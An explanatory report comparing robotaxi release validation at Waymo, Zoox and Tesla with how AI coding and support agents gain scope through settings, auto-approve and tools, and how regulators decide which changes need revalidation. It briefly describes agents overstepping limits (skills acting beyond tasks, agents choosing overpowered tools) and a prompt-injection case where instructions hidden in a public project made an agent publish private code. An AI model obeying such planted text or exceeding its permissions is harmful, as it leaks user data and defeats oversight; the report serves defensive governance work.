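Koopman's argument about robotaxi companies in general applies to Waymo's arrangement. The people who write Waymo's safety case are independent of those who run the evaluation methods, which meets part of Koopman's test. But they still work for the company, and the final decision belongs to the Safety Board, whose members in 2020 included executives responsible for engineering and the product. Koopman also asks whether an independent assessor can veto a release. Favarò and colleagues describe no such power for the safety case team.

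Waymo's nearest answer is an outside audit. In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had reviewed how it manages its safety case by reading its policies, interviewing staff and checking that teams followed the procedures. The auditors found the program met an international standard for safety cases and an industry consortium's guidance. This is useful evidence that Waymo does what it describes. But a company can follow a sound procedure and still approve a bad release if its targets are too loose, and the announcement does not mention any audit of whether the targets were strict enough. It also does not mention UL 4600.

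Five years earlier, Webb and colleagues at Waymo had argued that some outside methods for judging readiness suit cars sold to the public better than a fleet the developer owns, because Waymo can watch its cars constantly and correct problems quickly. Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* challenges that claim with three cases, involving flooded roads, school buses and freeway construction zones. Each time, Waymo kept operating after a quick fix, had further incidents and eventually issued a recall. Monitoring helped the company detect some of these failures, but its first fixes did not solve them.

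More disclosure would help even without an outside veto. Koopman (2024) recommends that companies state their release criteria in advance and track the results. Waymo has published its criteria but not the thresholds. The Center for Auto Safety (2025), a consumer group, goes further and has regulators check whether competent, independent auditors have passed the company's safety case.

### What Zoox has disclosed

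Unlike Waymo, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox believes the risks can be added up. It estimates the risks from its driving software, vehicles and operations, including mistakes by remote staff, and combines them into predicted miles per collision, injury and death. According to Zoox (2026), this estimate must meet the company's targets before any safety-relevant change to software, hardware or operations can go ahead.

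The targets are relative to human driving on the ODD's mix of road speeds, so they can change when the ODD does. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles on slow roads and two on faster ones. If 20% of a robotaxi's miles are on the faster roads, the human benchmark is 1.2 injury crashes per million miles. If an expansion raises that share to 50%, the benchmark becomes 1.5. Zoox could then have more injuries per mile than before and still compare just as well with human drivers.

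Zoox aims to be "significantly safer" than people, but it does not define "significantly" or publish its fleet's current score, as The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) points out. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) notes that the framework is the company's own method, not an independent certification.

Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so a safety driver cannot take over as one can in a Waymo. Zoox therefore makes its final road checks in other vehicles fitted with the same software and monitored by human drivers, and tests the robotaxi's hardware separately. The results carry over only if the software perceives and drives in much the same way in both vehicles. Qi Hommes, a Zoox vice president who also contributed to Waymo's 2020 paper, told Axios that the company had to rely more on analysis and simulation than on driving a lot of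 miles. Zoox has since compared its predictions with about 3 million miles of real driving, which is enough to check the predicted rate of minor collisions but far too little to check the predicted rate of deaths.

A single total is easier to use as a gate than twelve separate results, but it leaves out any hazard that nobody has modeled. In July 2026 Zoox recalled all 105 of its robotaxis after one drove into an active fire scene in Las Vegas. According to the recall report (NHTSA, 2026), software in use since April might not detect heavy smoke. Zoox also tests rare emergencies separately, requiring its cars to do at least as well as a competent human driver, but neither that test nor the total kept the faulty software off the road.

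In March 2026, Zoox enlarged its service areas in San Francisco and Las Vegas and announced limited service in Austin and Miami, according to eWeek's *Zoox Robotaxi Refresh Hinges on NHTSA Decision for Driverless Design*. In July, federal regulators granted it an exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year, according to *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels* (Tolomia, 2026). Zoox's framework explains how the company evaluates any such step but does not give the results for a particular city.

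### What Tesla has disclosed

Tesla has disclosed much less about how it decides that its robotaxis are ready for a new place. In March 2026, Electrek (2026) reported that the company aimed to enter seven more cities by the end of June. Tesla opened service in small parts of Dallas and Houston in April. By then, according to Electrek (2026), it had reported 15 crashes to federal regulators since its Austin launch. It had redacted the description of every crash as confidential business information, whereas Waymo and Zoox publish theirs.

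Smart Cities Dive reported that by the summer, a Tesla executive was telling investors that unsupervised cars had driven more than 380,000 miles in six cities with "zero notable incidents". That is an average of about 63,000 miles per city. This claim of no notable incidents is hard to evaluate because outsiders cannot read the crash descriptions to judge which incidents were notable.

Tesla has published more about its supervised driving system, which requires a person to watch the road. Tesla's *Article 39* presents collision rates by type of road and results from fixed test routes in six European cities. It also acknowledges that the company can only partly control for differences in exposure. Tesla prepared this evidence to support an application for regulatory approval in Europe. The evidence concerns supervised driving, so it cannot show that the company's driverless cars are ready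 for Dallas or Houston.

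## Widening an AI agent's scope through settings

Waymo's Safety Board must approve a new release before it reaches the fleet. Common AI agent products require no similar approval, and an employee acting alone can often widen an agent's scope in the middle of a task.

The public documentation for two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, is detailed enough to show how settings can widen an agent's scope. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control in Codex. A sandbox limits which files and networks the agent's commands can touch, and an approval policy sets when the agent must stop and ask. Claude Code has a similar division. A retailer's support agent would have different settings menus, but its operator could make the same kinds of change.

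| Change | Who can usually make it | When it takes effect | What they need first | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a tool or connector | The user, unless an administrator restricts the choice | Within minutes | A login or access token | An entry in a configuration file |
| Widen an account's access rights | Whoever controls the account | At once, or at the next login | Nothing from the agent product | A change in the other service's settings, not the agent's |
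| Add a command to the allowed list | The user, at a prompt | With the next action | One menu choice | A line in a settings file |
| Turn on auto-approve | The user, unless an administrator blocks it | At once | A keypress or a launch option | An on-screen label, and a log if someone has turned logging on |
| Edit the instructions | Anyone who can edit the file | Usually the next session | Nothing | The file's edit history, if the company keeps one |
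| Add memory or scheduled runs | The user or developer | The next session or run | A task and a time, for a schedule | Saved notes or a schedule entry |
| Let the agent start other agents | The user or developer | Often the same session | At most a short description of each agent | A definition file or the session log |
| Replace the model | The supplier | When the supplier switches versions | Nothing from the customer | Release notes, and a log if someone has turned logging on |

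Neither product asks for test results before any of these changes. A company that wants evidence first has to write that rule itself.

### Tools, access rights and memory

Agents often connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for discovering and calling tools. A user can add an MCP server, the program that supplies the tools, unless the company restricts which servers are allowed. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, an administrator can publish a list of approved servers, and Codex then disables any server whose name and identity don't both match an entry.

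A connector can do more than its name suggests. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) reports a scan of 2,562 MCP applications, of which 1,438 used functions for network access and 1,237 used functions for system resources. Many of these applications will need those functions, but an employee who adds a calendar connector is unlikely to check what else it can do.

Wider account rights can extend an agent's reach without any change to the agent's settings. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. A user asks an agent to summarize the open issues in one project, which takes two read-only tools. If the user has connected the agent with an older type of access token, the agent has about 40 tools that work in every project the user can open, and 16 of them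 can make changes. In one reported attack, instructions hidden in a public project led an agent to read its user's private projects and publish them.

A token limited to reading that one project would have prevented the attack. It would also have blocked the user's next task, fixing a failing build, which requires changing code. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly explains that developers are tempted to supply many tools and credentials at the start because agents' usefulness comes from their flexibility. Some products automatically narrow the access again. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the web version of Claude Code passes on GitHub requests only for the projects attached to the current session.

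Memory also affects an agent's scope, though less obviously. Parkinson and colleagues point out that information stays in an agent's context after the agent loses permission to read its source. They adopt a security rule that lets an agent combine at most two of three things in one session: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to change things or send data out. Their version of the rule assumes that the operator wipes the agent's memory when the session ends. An agent with lasting memory could read customer records on Monday, gain an email tool on Friday, and send out what it had read, even if it no longer had access to the records.

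### Acting without asking

When Claude Code asks to run a command, the user can approve it once or tell the agent not to ask again. According to Anthropic, the second choice normally saves a permanent rule that applies throughout the project, but permission to edit files lapses when the session ends. Approving one compound command can save up to five rules, and some short rules are very broad. For example, `devbox run` starts other programs inside a development environment, so a rule allowing every command that begins with those words also allows the agent to delete files.

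Auto-approve removes many prompts at once. A Claude Code user can switch modes by pressing Shift+Tab. A Codex user can turn off the prompts but keep the sandbox, so the agent works more independently but can't access anything new. Another Codex option, which OpenAI labels dangerous and gives the short name "yolo", removes both the prompts and the sandbox.

Both products can also let a second AI model approve actions. This is common outside coding too. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they tended to offer AI checks as the only alternative to constant permission prompts, and users could not always control those checks.

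The software around the model enforces an agent's permissions, so editing the agent's instructions doesn't change what it is permitted to do. New instructions can still lead the agent to use its existing permissions for a different purpose. Text written for an automatic reviewer is an exception, because editing it changes what the agent may do on its own. For example, Anthropic lets a company tell Claude Code's reviewer which code repositories, storage and domains to trust, so that the reviewer stops blocking routine work there.

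Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* notes that Claude Code and Codex both support scheduled runs and helper agents. Nobody is present during a scheduled run to answer an approval prompt. When run unattended with no permission mode set, recent versions of Claude Code refuse any action that would need approval. The documentation suggests adding allow rules or starting in auto mode, so a developer who only wants a nightly job to finish may have to widen the agent's permissions.

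Delegating to a helper agent can make a system more autonomous without a new permission. Safin and Balta point out that this happens when a specialized agent takes over a step that a person used to handle. The helper may also get more access than its step requires, such as when an agent that only translates customer messages can use the main agent's refund tool.

### What administrators can lock

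In Codex, OpenAI separates requirements, which users cannot override, from managed defaults, which they can. An administrator can use requirements to forbid running Codex without prompts or outside the sandbox. If the company sets this policy only as a default, an employee can change it during a session. Codex restores the default at the next launch, so an administrator who checks only the starting settings would not see the change.

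Requirements can also fail to apply. When a company distributes them through OpenAI's cloud service, Codex saves a copy on the user's computer. If that copy is missing or out of date and Codex cannot download a new one, Codex starts without the cloud requirements. OpenAI advises administrators to compare local settings with company policy periodically.

Logs can help, but Codex does not export them by default. Once someone turns on export, the logs show which model, sandbox and approval policy a session started with, and whether a person approved each action or a setting allowed it. They don't show why the company considered the setting safe.

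OpenAI's own Codex configuration is fairly strict. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a sandbox that employees must use, an automatic reviewer, and a network policy that requires approval for unfamiliar domains. But OpenAI knows the product better than almost any customer, so its settings are a poor guide to a typical company's.

### When a supplier makes the change

Anthropic has changed how independently Claude Code works for users who never adjusted the setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview that developers had to turn on. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, auto mode is now the default for terminal sessions and the VS Code editor on every plan.

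A developer who never chose a mode used to see a prompt before most edits and commands. After an update, a second model reviews actions instead and blocks those that go beyond the request or seem to result from hostile content. That may be a better check than a user who approves nearly every prompt. Anthropic also shows a notice the first time, generally respects any other mode the user has saved, and lets administrators turn this auto mode off. But for a developer who saved no preference, the agent does more without human approval even though the settings file is unchanged.

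Replacing the main model can leave just as little trace in the customer's files. If a company selects a model by a general name such as "Opus" instead of an exact version, the supplier decides when a new version takes over. The new model has the same tools and limits, but it may use the tools differently, for example by calling one that the old model ignored. Waymo reviews new driving software before it reaches the road, but a company that lets its supplier choose the version may not start testing a new model until it is already answering customers.

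Tools can change in the same way. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined agent setups in public GitHub repositories. Of the 1,063 setups with MCP configuration, 260 (24.5%) named a tool package without fixing its version, so the next installation could fetch different code even if the configuration stayed the same. Checking that an approved file is unchanged does not solve this. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) found that, in 20 public repositories, such a check would have missed 296 of 542 changes to files that the approved run reads.

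### Anthropic's study of agent use

In Anthropic's February 2026 study, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does from when it starts until it next stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

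There are other plausible explanations. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in auto-approve may reflect people finding the setting they preferred. Less trusting users may also have stopped using the product, which would raise the average among those who remained. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), but 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures therefore cannot show whether users' growing trust was justified.

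The growth from under 25 minutes to over 45 was limited to the longest 0.1% of turns. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, and the longest turns shortened somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. At Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December, and human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This suggests that employees were not simply accepting worse results to supervise less.

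The agent also limited its own independence by stopping to ask for clarification. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on the most complex tasks it stopped more often than people interrupted it. This can help when nobody is watching each step, but only if the agent recognizes that it is unsure. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moment.

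The evidence on other companies' agents comes from the sample of tool calls in which 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks (67% of calls), where errors may be hardest to spot, than on minimal ones (87%).

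All of this evidence comes from one supplier, and much of it concerns coding. The Claude model that labeled the calls sometimes reported human involvement where manual checks found none, so the true share is probably lower than 73%. Because the researchers saw each call in isolation, they could not follow a sequence of harmless-looking actions to a harmful result. They also could not always distinguish real work from tests, or see whether someone checked the output later.

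The auto-approve figures are also out of date. In early 2026, new Claude Code users had to choose to stop approving actions, but auto mode is now the default. Auto mode differs from full auto-approve because it has an automatic reviewer, but the old 20% figure no longer indicates how often new users let the agent work without their approval.

A user study in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made mistakes. But users can only react to mistakes they notice, and auto-approve gives them fewer occasions to check what the agent is doing.

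### Access that agents do not need

Researchers have measured excess permissions mostly in public software, because companies rarely let outsiders inspect their agents. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 agent skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. It confirmed that 6,590 of them, or 9.6%, took actions beyond the user's task. About 45% of those collected or sent more data than the task required.

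Among 2,660 agent setups, Kapner and colleagues found 67 with broad advance permission to run programs, such as any program written in Python, and 101 with skills that approved broad sets of tools in advance. Including setups with unpinned packages, 409 (15.4%) had at least one of the three problems. The sample favored projects that advertise agent tooling, and the researchers read the settings without observing what the agents did. They also removed 62 findings after discovering that Claude Code still prompts the user for approval before certain dangerous uses of a command they had counted as unrestricted, which shows that a reviewer can misjudge a permission by reading the settings file alone.

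Often there is no written limit to check. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) covered about 10,000 public code repositories and found only 31 genuine declarations of permission scope in agents' configuration files.

Unneeded access matters partly because agents use it. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed more than 30% of the time.

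Evidence from inside companies comes mainly from security vendors, which profit from concern about the problem. Their measurements are more useful than their opinion surveys. Tenable (2026) found that 70% of the roles created for agents on Amazon's Bedrock service were inactive. A role is a set of permissions that software can take on, so an inactive role is unused access that a company has left in place. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) found that 2.4 million workers used only 4% of their permissions over 90 days. That study measured people's permissions, but an agent that runs under an employee's account can inherit all of them. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*, 31% of organizations reported letting agents run under human accounts, and 43% used shared service accounts.

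A separate Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by the security company Zenity, found that 53% of organizations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. This usually means the permissions in force were wider than the organization intended.

### The support agent, setting by setting

All eight kinds of change could widen the scope of the retailer's support agent. No study has measured which of them companies normally review, so the last column below is a judgement, based on the assumption that they review a change mainly when it needs another department's help or obviously involves money.

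| Change at the retailer | What becomes possible | Would someone outside the support team look first? |
|---|---|---|
| Connect the refund tool | The agent can pay customers | Probably: finance or IT has to connect it |
| Use an existing payments account | The agent may also be able to reach payments unrelated to support | Partly: IT may approve the connection without narrowing the account's rights |
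| Auto-approve refunds up to $50 | Wrong refunds go out before anyone sees them | Probably, because the change involves money |
| Tell the agent to refund late parcels as well as lost ones | The agent makes a new type of decision | Probably not: it looks like a wording change |
| Remember earlier conversations | One customer's details can appear in another's reply | Probably not |
| Work through the backlog overnight | Errors accumulate until morning | Probably not |
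| Add a helper that judges photos of damaged goods | One agent's mistake becomes another agent's evidence | Probably not |
| Accept the supplier's new model | The agent applies every existing permission differently | Probably not: nobody at the retailer made a change |

A security team might not notice the omissions. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a vendor survey of more than 300 security executives, found that fewer than half said they were confident they knew where their agents were, what those agents could access or what the agents were authorized to do. Some retailers will be more careful, as Dayos was when it scored every type of IT ticket before launch.

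The instruction about late parcels shows how much an unreviewed change can matter. Suppose the agent handles 40 refund requests a day for lost parcels and can pay up to $50 on each without approval, for a maximum of $2,000 a day. If late parcels add 160 requests a day, the maximum rises to $10,000. The manager who approved the $50 limit may have checked a month of refunds for lost parcels, where the main question is whether the parcel arrived. For late parcels, the agent also has to decide how late is too late and whether the customer was partly at fault, and nobody has checked whether it does that well.

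## Deciding which changes require new validation

The instruction about late parcels took effect without new validation because the retailer had no rule for separating material changes from routine ones. Such a rule has to identify risky changes before anyone tests them, so it relies on features visible in advance, such as a new type of road or new permission to spend money.

Regulators have designed these rules in four ways. California's DMV lists the changes that need approval, while the EU's AI Act sets a general test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a manufacturer's future changes in advance, and bank supervisors let each bank decide which of its models matter most. Regulators didn't design these rules for customer support agents, but a company could adopt any of the four designs as its internal policy.

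### A closed list

California lists seven material changes for robotaxis, and a company needs an amended permit only for changes on that list. The DMV has already made the hard judgements, so the company just has to compare its plans with the list. For example, a company needs an amendment to add one street outside its approved area, but not to replace all its driving software.

Two people who read such a list will usually agree on whether a change requires new validation. Outsiders can often check too, since a robotaxi in a new district is easy to spot. But the list covers only the changes its writers anticipated, and it is slow to revise. The DMV took eight years to add its last two items. Suppliers introduce new agent settings far more often than that, so a company that used such a list for its agents would have to keep revising it.

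### A general test

The AI Act's test applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must first carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, human oversight and risk management. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that the provider had "not foreseen or planned" in that assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or modifies its intended purpose.

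*Article 43* of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment for a substantially modified system, even if the same customer keeps using it. The provider makes the initial judgement about whether a change is substantial. In most of the act's high-risk areas, it also carries out the new assessment without an outside body, although national authorities can enforce the rules later. A customer that substantially modifies a system becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties.

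CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) illustrates the test with a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the HR department starts using it to judge employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the change is probably substantial. The answer is less clear if the department only lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings, or if the vendor replaces the underlying language model. Either change could affect who gets an interview, even though lowering the cut-off requires no new code or training data.

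A general criterion can catch a harmful change that no list mentions. But a provider may have to test a change to find out whether it needs testing, because only the results will show whether accuracy has fallen for some applicants. The EU AI Act's wording adds to the uncertainty, because its definition covers a change that affects compliance, while Recital 128 in its preamble covers one that "may affect" it. The recital's two examples, a new operating system and a new software architecture, offer little help with changes to prompts and permissions.

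The EU's general guide to product rules is more practical. As CERRE summarizes it, a change is substantial if it creates a hazard or level of risk that the original assessment did not cover and requires new protective measures. The manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on parts that the change doesn't affect.

Whether a change requires new validation depends heavily on how broadly the provider wrote its first assessment. If it described an agent's purpose as "customer service", it could argue that issuing refunds was always part of that purpose. The provider would then have to show that the system met the requirements across that whole purpose, but this discourages overly broad descriptions only if someone checks the evidence.

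The Commission has also used a numerical threshold for companies that modify general-purpose AI models. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that a modification can create a new model if it uses a third of the compute used to train the original. A number is easier to apply than a general test, but a configuration change to an agent would never reach this threshold because it involves no training.

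The high-risk rules are not yet in force. A July 2026 amendment from the Council of the EU and the European Parliament postponed them until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Systems on the market before those dates can stay exempt until their providers make a "significant change" to the design. In June 2026, CERRE reported that the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification, though it had published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox lists high-risk areas including employment, education and essential services, but none obviously covers parcel refunds. The retailer could borrow the EU's test, but the law probably wouldn't require it to.

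### A plan approved in advance

The FDA's predetermined change control plans let a medical device manufacturer get approval for future changes before making them. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve these plans. The manufacturer does not need a new application for a change that is "consistent with" its approved plan.

Under the FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes to a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes each intended change, explains how it will develop and test the change and what results will count as a pass, and assesses the benefits and risks. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer runs the tests itself and can release an update under the plan only if the update passes. A change outside the plan is subject to the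 ordinary rules, which may require a new application.

The FDA accepted one such plan before the 2022 law. In February 2020, it authorized Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff capture ultrasound images of the heart, along with the manufacturer's plan for future modifications.

With a plan, a company sets the passing score before it knows how an update will perform, and before a launch date depends on the result. It can also fix faults quickly without giving up testing. But it can only plan for changes it can describe precisely. A retailer, for example, could write a good plan for new versions of its language model, but not for whatever tools its support team might want next year.

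A plan can also cover too small a part of the system. CERRE imagines a hospital where one AI system rates patients' surgical risk and another uses the ratings to set ward alarms. An update to the rating system, made under an approved plan, improves its accuracy for elderly patients. It also shifts the ratings, so the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system. The retailer could have the same problem if it updated the helper that assesses photos of damaged goods and tested only that helper.

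### Materiality set by the firm

Banks use statistical models to price loans, detect fraud and estimate losses. In model risk management, a bank ranks these models by materiality, or importance, and checks the most material ones most carefully. US supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* states that "Model purpose, together with model exposure, determines model materiality." Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions, and the bank might measure it by the size of a loan portfolio.

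The bank makes this judgement itself. For a model it considers immaterial, it may only have to keep a record, monitor performance and watch for conditions that could make it material. When a bank extends a model to a new use, good practice "involves considering additional analysis", which is weaker than requiring the analysis. The guidance also recommends that experts with enough independence and influence to force changes should challenge the bank's models. But *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, confirms that supervisors will not criticize a bank just for not following the guidance.

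This guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that the exclusion makes it even harder for regulators to discuss and compare banks' agents. Its lead author, Mike Hsu, formerly ran the OCC. The paper cites a report from the bank BNY that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on an internal platform. In April, the agencies said they would soon ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

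In November 2026, the OCC published a separate framework to help its examiners evaluate AI, which it now calls "super intelligence". The OCC (2026) suggests classifying risk by the possible consequences, how much agency the bank has transferred to the system and how closely people oversee it. It says a simple agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. But the framework does not establish supervisory expectations for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out.

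The UK and Canada also let banks rank their own models, but neither excludes generative AI. The UK's supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, applies to banks that are allowed to calculate capital requirements with their own models. These banks rank models by complexity and materiality, which can include the number of customers affected. Canada's Guideline E-23 takes effect on May 1, 2027, and explicitly includes AI and machine learning.

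An advantage of using exposure is that it reflects how widely a system is used, while California's list doesn't include fleet size. If a bank applies the same model to ten times as many loans, the model becomes more material even though it hasn't changed. The weakness is that the company proposing a change also decides how much the change matters.

### Six changes to the support agent

The table below applies each design to six possible changes at the retailer. One change gives the refund tool to the agent, which until then only drafts replies. For the other five, the agent can already issue refunds of up to $50 with an employee's approval.

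The regulators' rules do not apply to this agent, so the answers are judgements about how each design would work as company policy. The closed list adapts California's items. For example, a new type of task replaces a new type of road, and a new group of customers replaces a new area. The general test treats the agent as if it were a high-risk system. The advance plan covers new models, Spanish and refunds of up to $100, and includes tests for each.

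| Change | Closed list | General test | Advance plan | Firm's own materiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the agent read product reviews | No: not listed | Unclear: depends on the effect on accuracy and security | Not in the plan, so the ordinary rules apply | Light check: the change involves no money |
| Add the refund tool | Yes: a new type of task | Yes: a new purpose | Yes: outside the intended use | Yes: a new purpose, and real money |
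| Raise the refund limit from $50 to $100 | Yes: well above the approved limit | Probably not: the purpose is the same | Planned tests only | Depends on how much the agent pays out |
| Auto-approve refunds | Yes: more independence | Probably: it removes human oversight | Yes: not in the plan, and it removes a safeguard | Unclear: same purpose and same money |
| Answer customers in Spanish | Yes: a new group of customers | Unclear: depends on accuracy in Spanish | Planned tests only | Light check, unless many customers use it |
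| Accept the supplier's new model | No: not listed | Unclear: depends on what the first assessment foresaw | Planned tests only | Yes, in proportion to the agent's importance |

Only the refund tool needs full validation under all four designs. The designs differ most on the supplier's new model. Under the closed list, the retailer could accept it with no checks. A plan would require tests but no new approval. A bank that followed its own guidance would check a supplier's model in proportion to the model's importance.

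The banking formula doesn't clearly cover auto-approve. One manager could argue that neither purpose nor exposure has changed, because the agent still issues refunds from the same budget. Another could argue that the agent's output matters more now because it is the final decision. The OCC's November framework would resolve the disagreement because it counts human oversight separately.

Judging a change in isolation is dangerous, as the product reviews show. Anyone can write a review, so if an agent already has the refund tool, letting it read reviews gives strangers another place to hide an instruction to pay out money. Yet none of the designs clearly requires full validation for a read-only source.

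### Triggers that catch too much or too little

A company could decide whether to validate a change by comparing the cost of a review with the loss the review is likely to prevent. Suppose a review costs $500 in staff time and would catch any fault. A change with a 1% chance of causing $20,000 in wrong refunds has an expected loss of $200, so it isn't worth a review of its own. Five such changes have a combined expected loss of $1,000, which justifies a $500 review of all five together, but a company that judges every change separately will never do that review.

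Requiring validation for more changes doesn't necessarily help. If every edited sentence needs full validation, employees will submit their changes in batches. If the agent then starts overpaying customers, someone has to work out which of 20 edits caused it. Employees may also describe a change as maintenance to avoid the queue. Reviewers who see dozens of trivial requests a week may stop reading them closely.

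CERRE warns that reading "substantial modification" too broadly would discourage companies from improving their systems. Its members include Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrower reading, but the concern is reasonable. Under the EU's grace period, the provider of an exempt hiring tool could lose the exemption by redesigning it, even if the new design were fairer to applicants, so the provider might keep the old design.

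If a trigger is too coarse, people can make a large change through a series of small ones that don't require validation. For example, if the retailer requires validation only when someone raises the refund limit by more than 25%, employees could raise it from $50 to $62, then to $77, $96 and $120, more than doubling it without validation. This could happen even if no one meant to evade the rule, because a different manager could make each increase for a sensible reason.

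The retailer can prevent this by measuring each increase from the last validated limit, as California now does for speed. Any limit above $62.50 would then need validation. But employees could still split a change across several settings. If the limit rises from $50 to $60 and the number of refund requests the agent handles rises from 40 to 48 a day, each grows by 20%, but the most the agent can pay out in a day grows by 44%, from $2,000 to $2,880.

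A company could also split a task across several systems. A bank might divide a large loan portfolio among models that each look immaterial, and the retailer might give three agents separate refund budgets. The Federal Reserve advises banks to assess model risk both individually and in aggregate, because models can depend on one another or share the same data and assumptions. The retailer should likewise apply its daily limit to all its agents together.

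Some small changes will still avoid revalidation under any rule applied to each change separately. CERRE suggests that EU regulators could periodically check whether a series of minor updates adds up to a substantial modification, although this would create more work for providers. Hsu and colleagues mention a stricter option: an agent's approval expires after a set number of days unless someone renews it with fresh information.

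### A trigger list for agents

Hsu and colleagues propose a written profile for each agent that states what the agent may do and what evidence supports that. Under their method, a change can invalidate the profile, require partial retesting, or have no effect on it. A new kind of work, an action with more serious consequences, or the removal of a critical control would normally invalidate the profile. Their paper is a working draft, so the method has no track record yet, but it allows for an option between full validation and none.

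The list below uses the same three outcomes and adds triggers for the problems at the retailer. The retailer should compare each change with the last configuration it validated, not with the settings just before the change.

| Change since the last validation | What the retailer does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can take an action that is harder to undo than any it could take before | Full validation | Good drafts are weak evidence that it will make good payments |
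| A person no longer approves an action, or approves it without really checking | Full validation | Mistakes that employees used to catch will reach customers |
| The agent makes a new type of decision, even if only its instructions have changed | Full validation | The existing evidence covers different decisions |
| An agent that can pay, send or delete gains a source that outsiders can write to | Full validation | An attacker could hide instructions in the source |
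| Someone weakens a safeguard or lets the agent delegate to another agent | Full validation | Earlier results depended on the old safeguards and permissions |
| The most that all agents could pay out in a day without approval rises by more than 25% | Full validation | Small increases in different settings can add up to a large one |
| The language model or a tool changes version | Short retest | The same permissions can produce different behavior |
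| The agent gains an internal read-only source or a new language | Short retest | Much of the old evidence still applies, but accuracy may fall |
| Someone tightens a limit or corrects a typo | Record only | A delay could leave a known problem in place |

Under this list, adding the refund tool, auto-approve or access to product reviews needs full validation, while adding Spanish or switching to the supplier's new model needs a short retest. If the retest reveals a problem, the change needs full validation. Raising the refund limit to $100 needs no validation while an employee properly checks every refund. After the retailer switches to auto-approve, the same increase would need full validation because it would double the amount at risk.

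The 25% figure is arbitrary. A company should choose its own figure by working out how much money its agents could lose before anyone noticed, and whether it could afford that loss.

One trigger on the list concerns people, and the retailer cannot detect it from the agent's settings. Hsu and colleagues would classify an agent by how carefully people check its work in practice, whatever the settings require. They suggest looking at how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. A company can also insert harmless proposals that are deliberately wrong to see whether reviewers catch them. If employees approve every refund within two seconds, the agent is already close to running on auto-approve.

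Someone other than the person who wants a change should decide which row it belongs in. The retailer should also select an exact version of its supplier's model, so it can run the short retest before switching to a new one. If the supplier doesn't offer fixed versions, the retailer can run the short retest regularly, perhaps every week. It would still find out about a bad update after customers had started using it, but within days instead of months.

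## Testing a wider agent scope before switching it on

Under the retailer's trigger list, adding the refund tool needs full validation, so someone has to design tests that the agent could fail. The work has six steps:

1. Write down the old envelope and the new one.
2. List what the change makes newly possible.
3. Write test scenarios for everything on that list.
4. Set the pass marks.
5. Run the new scenarios and rerun the old tests.
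6. Record the exact version of the model, tools and settings that passed.

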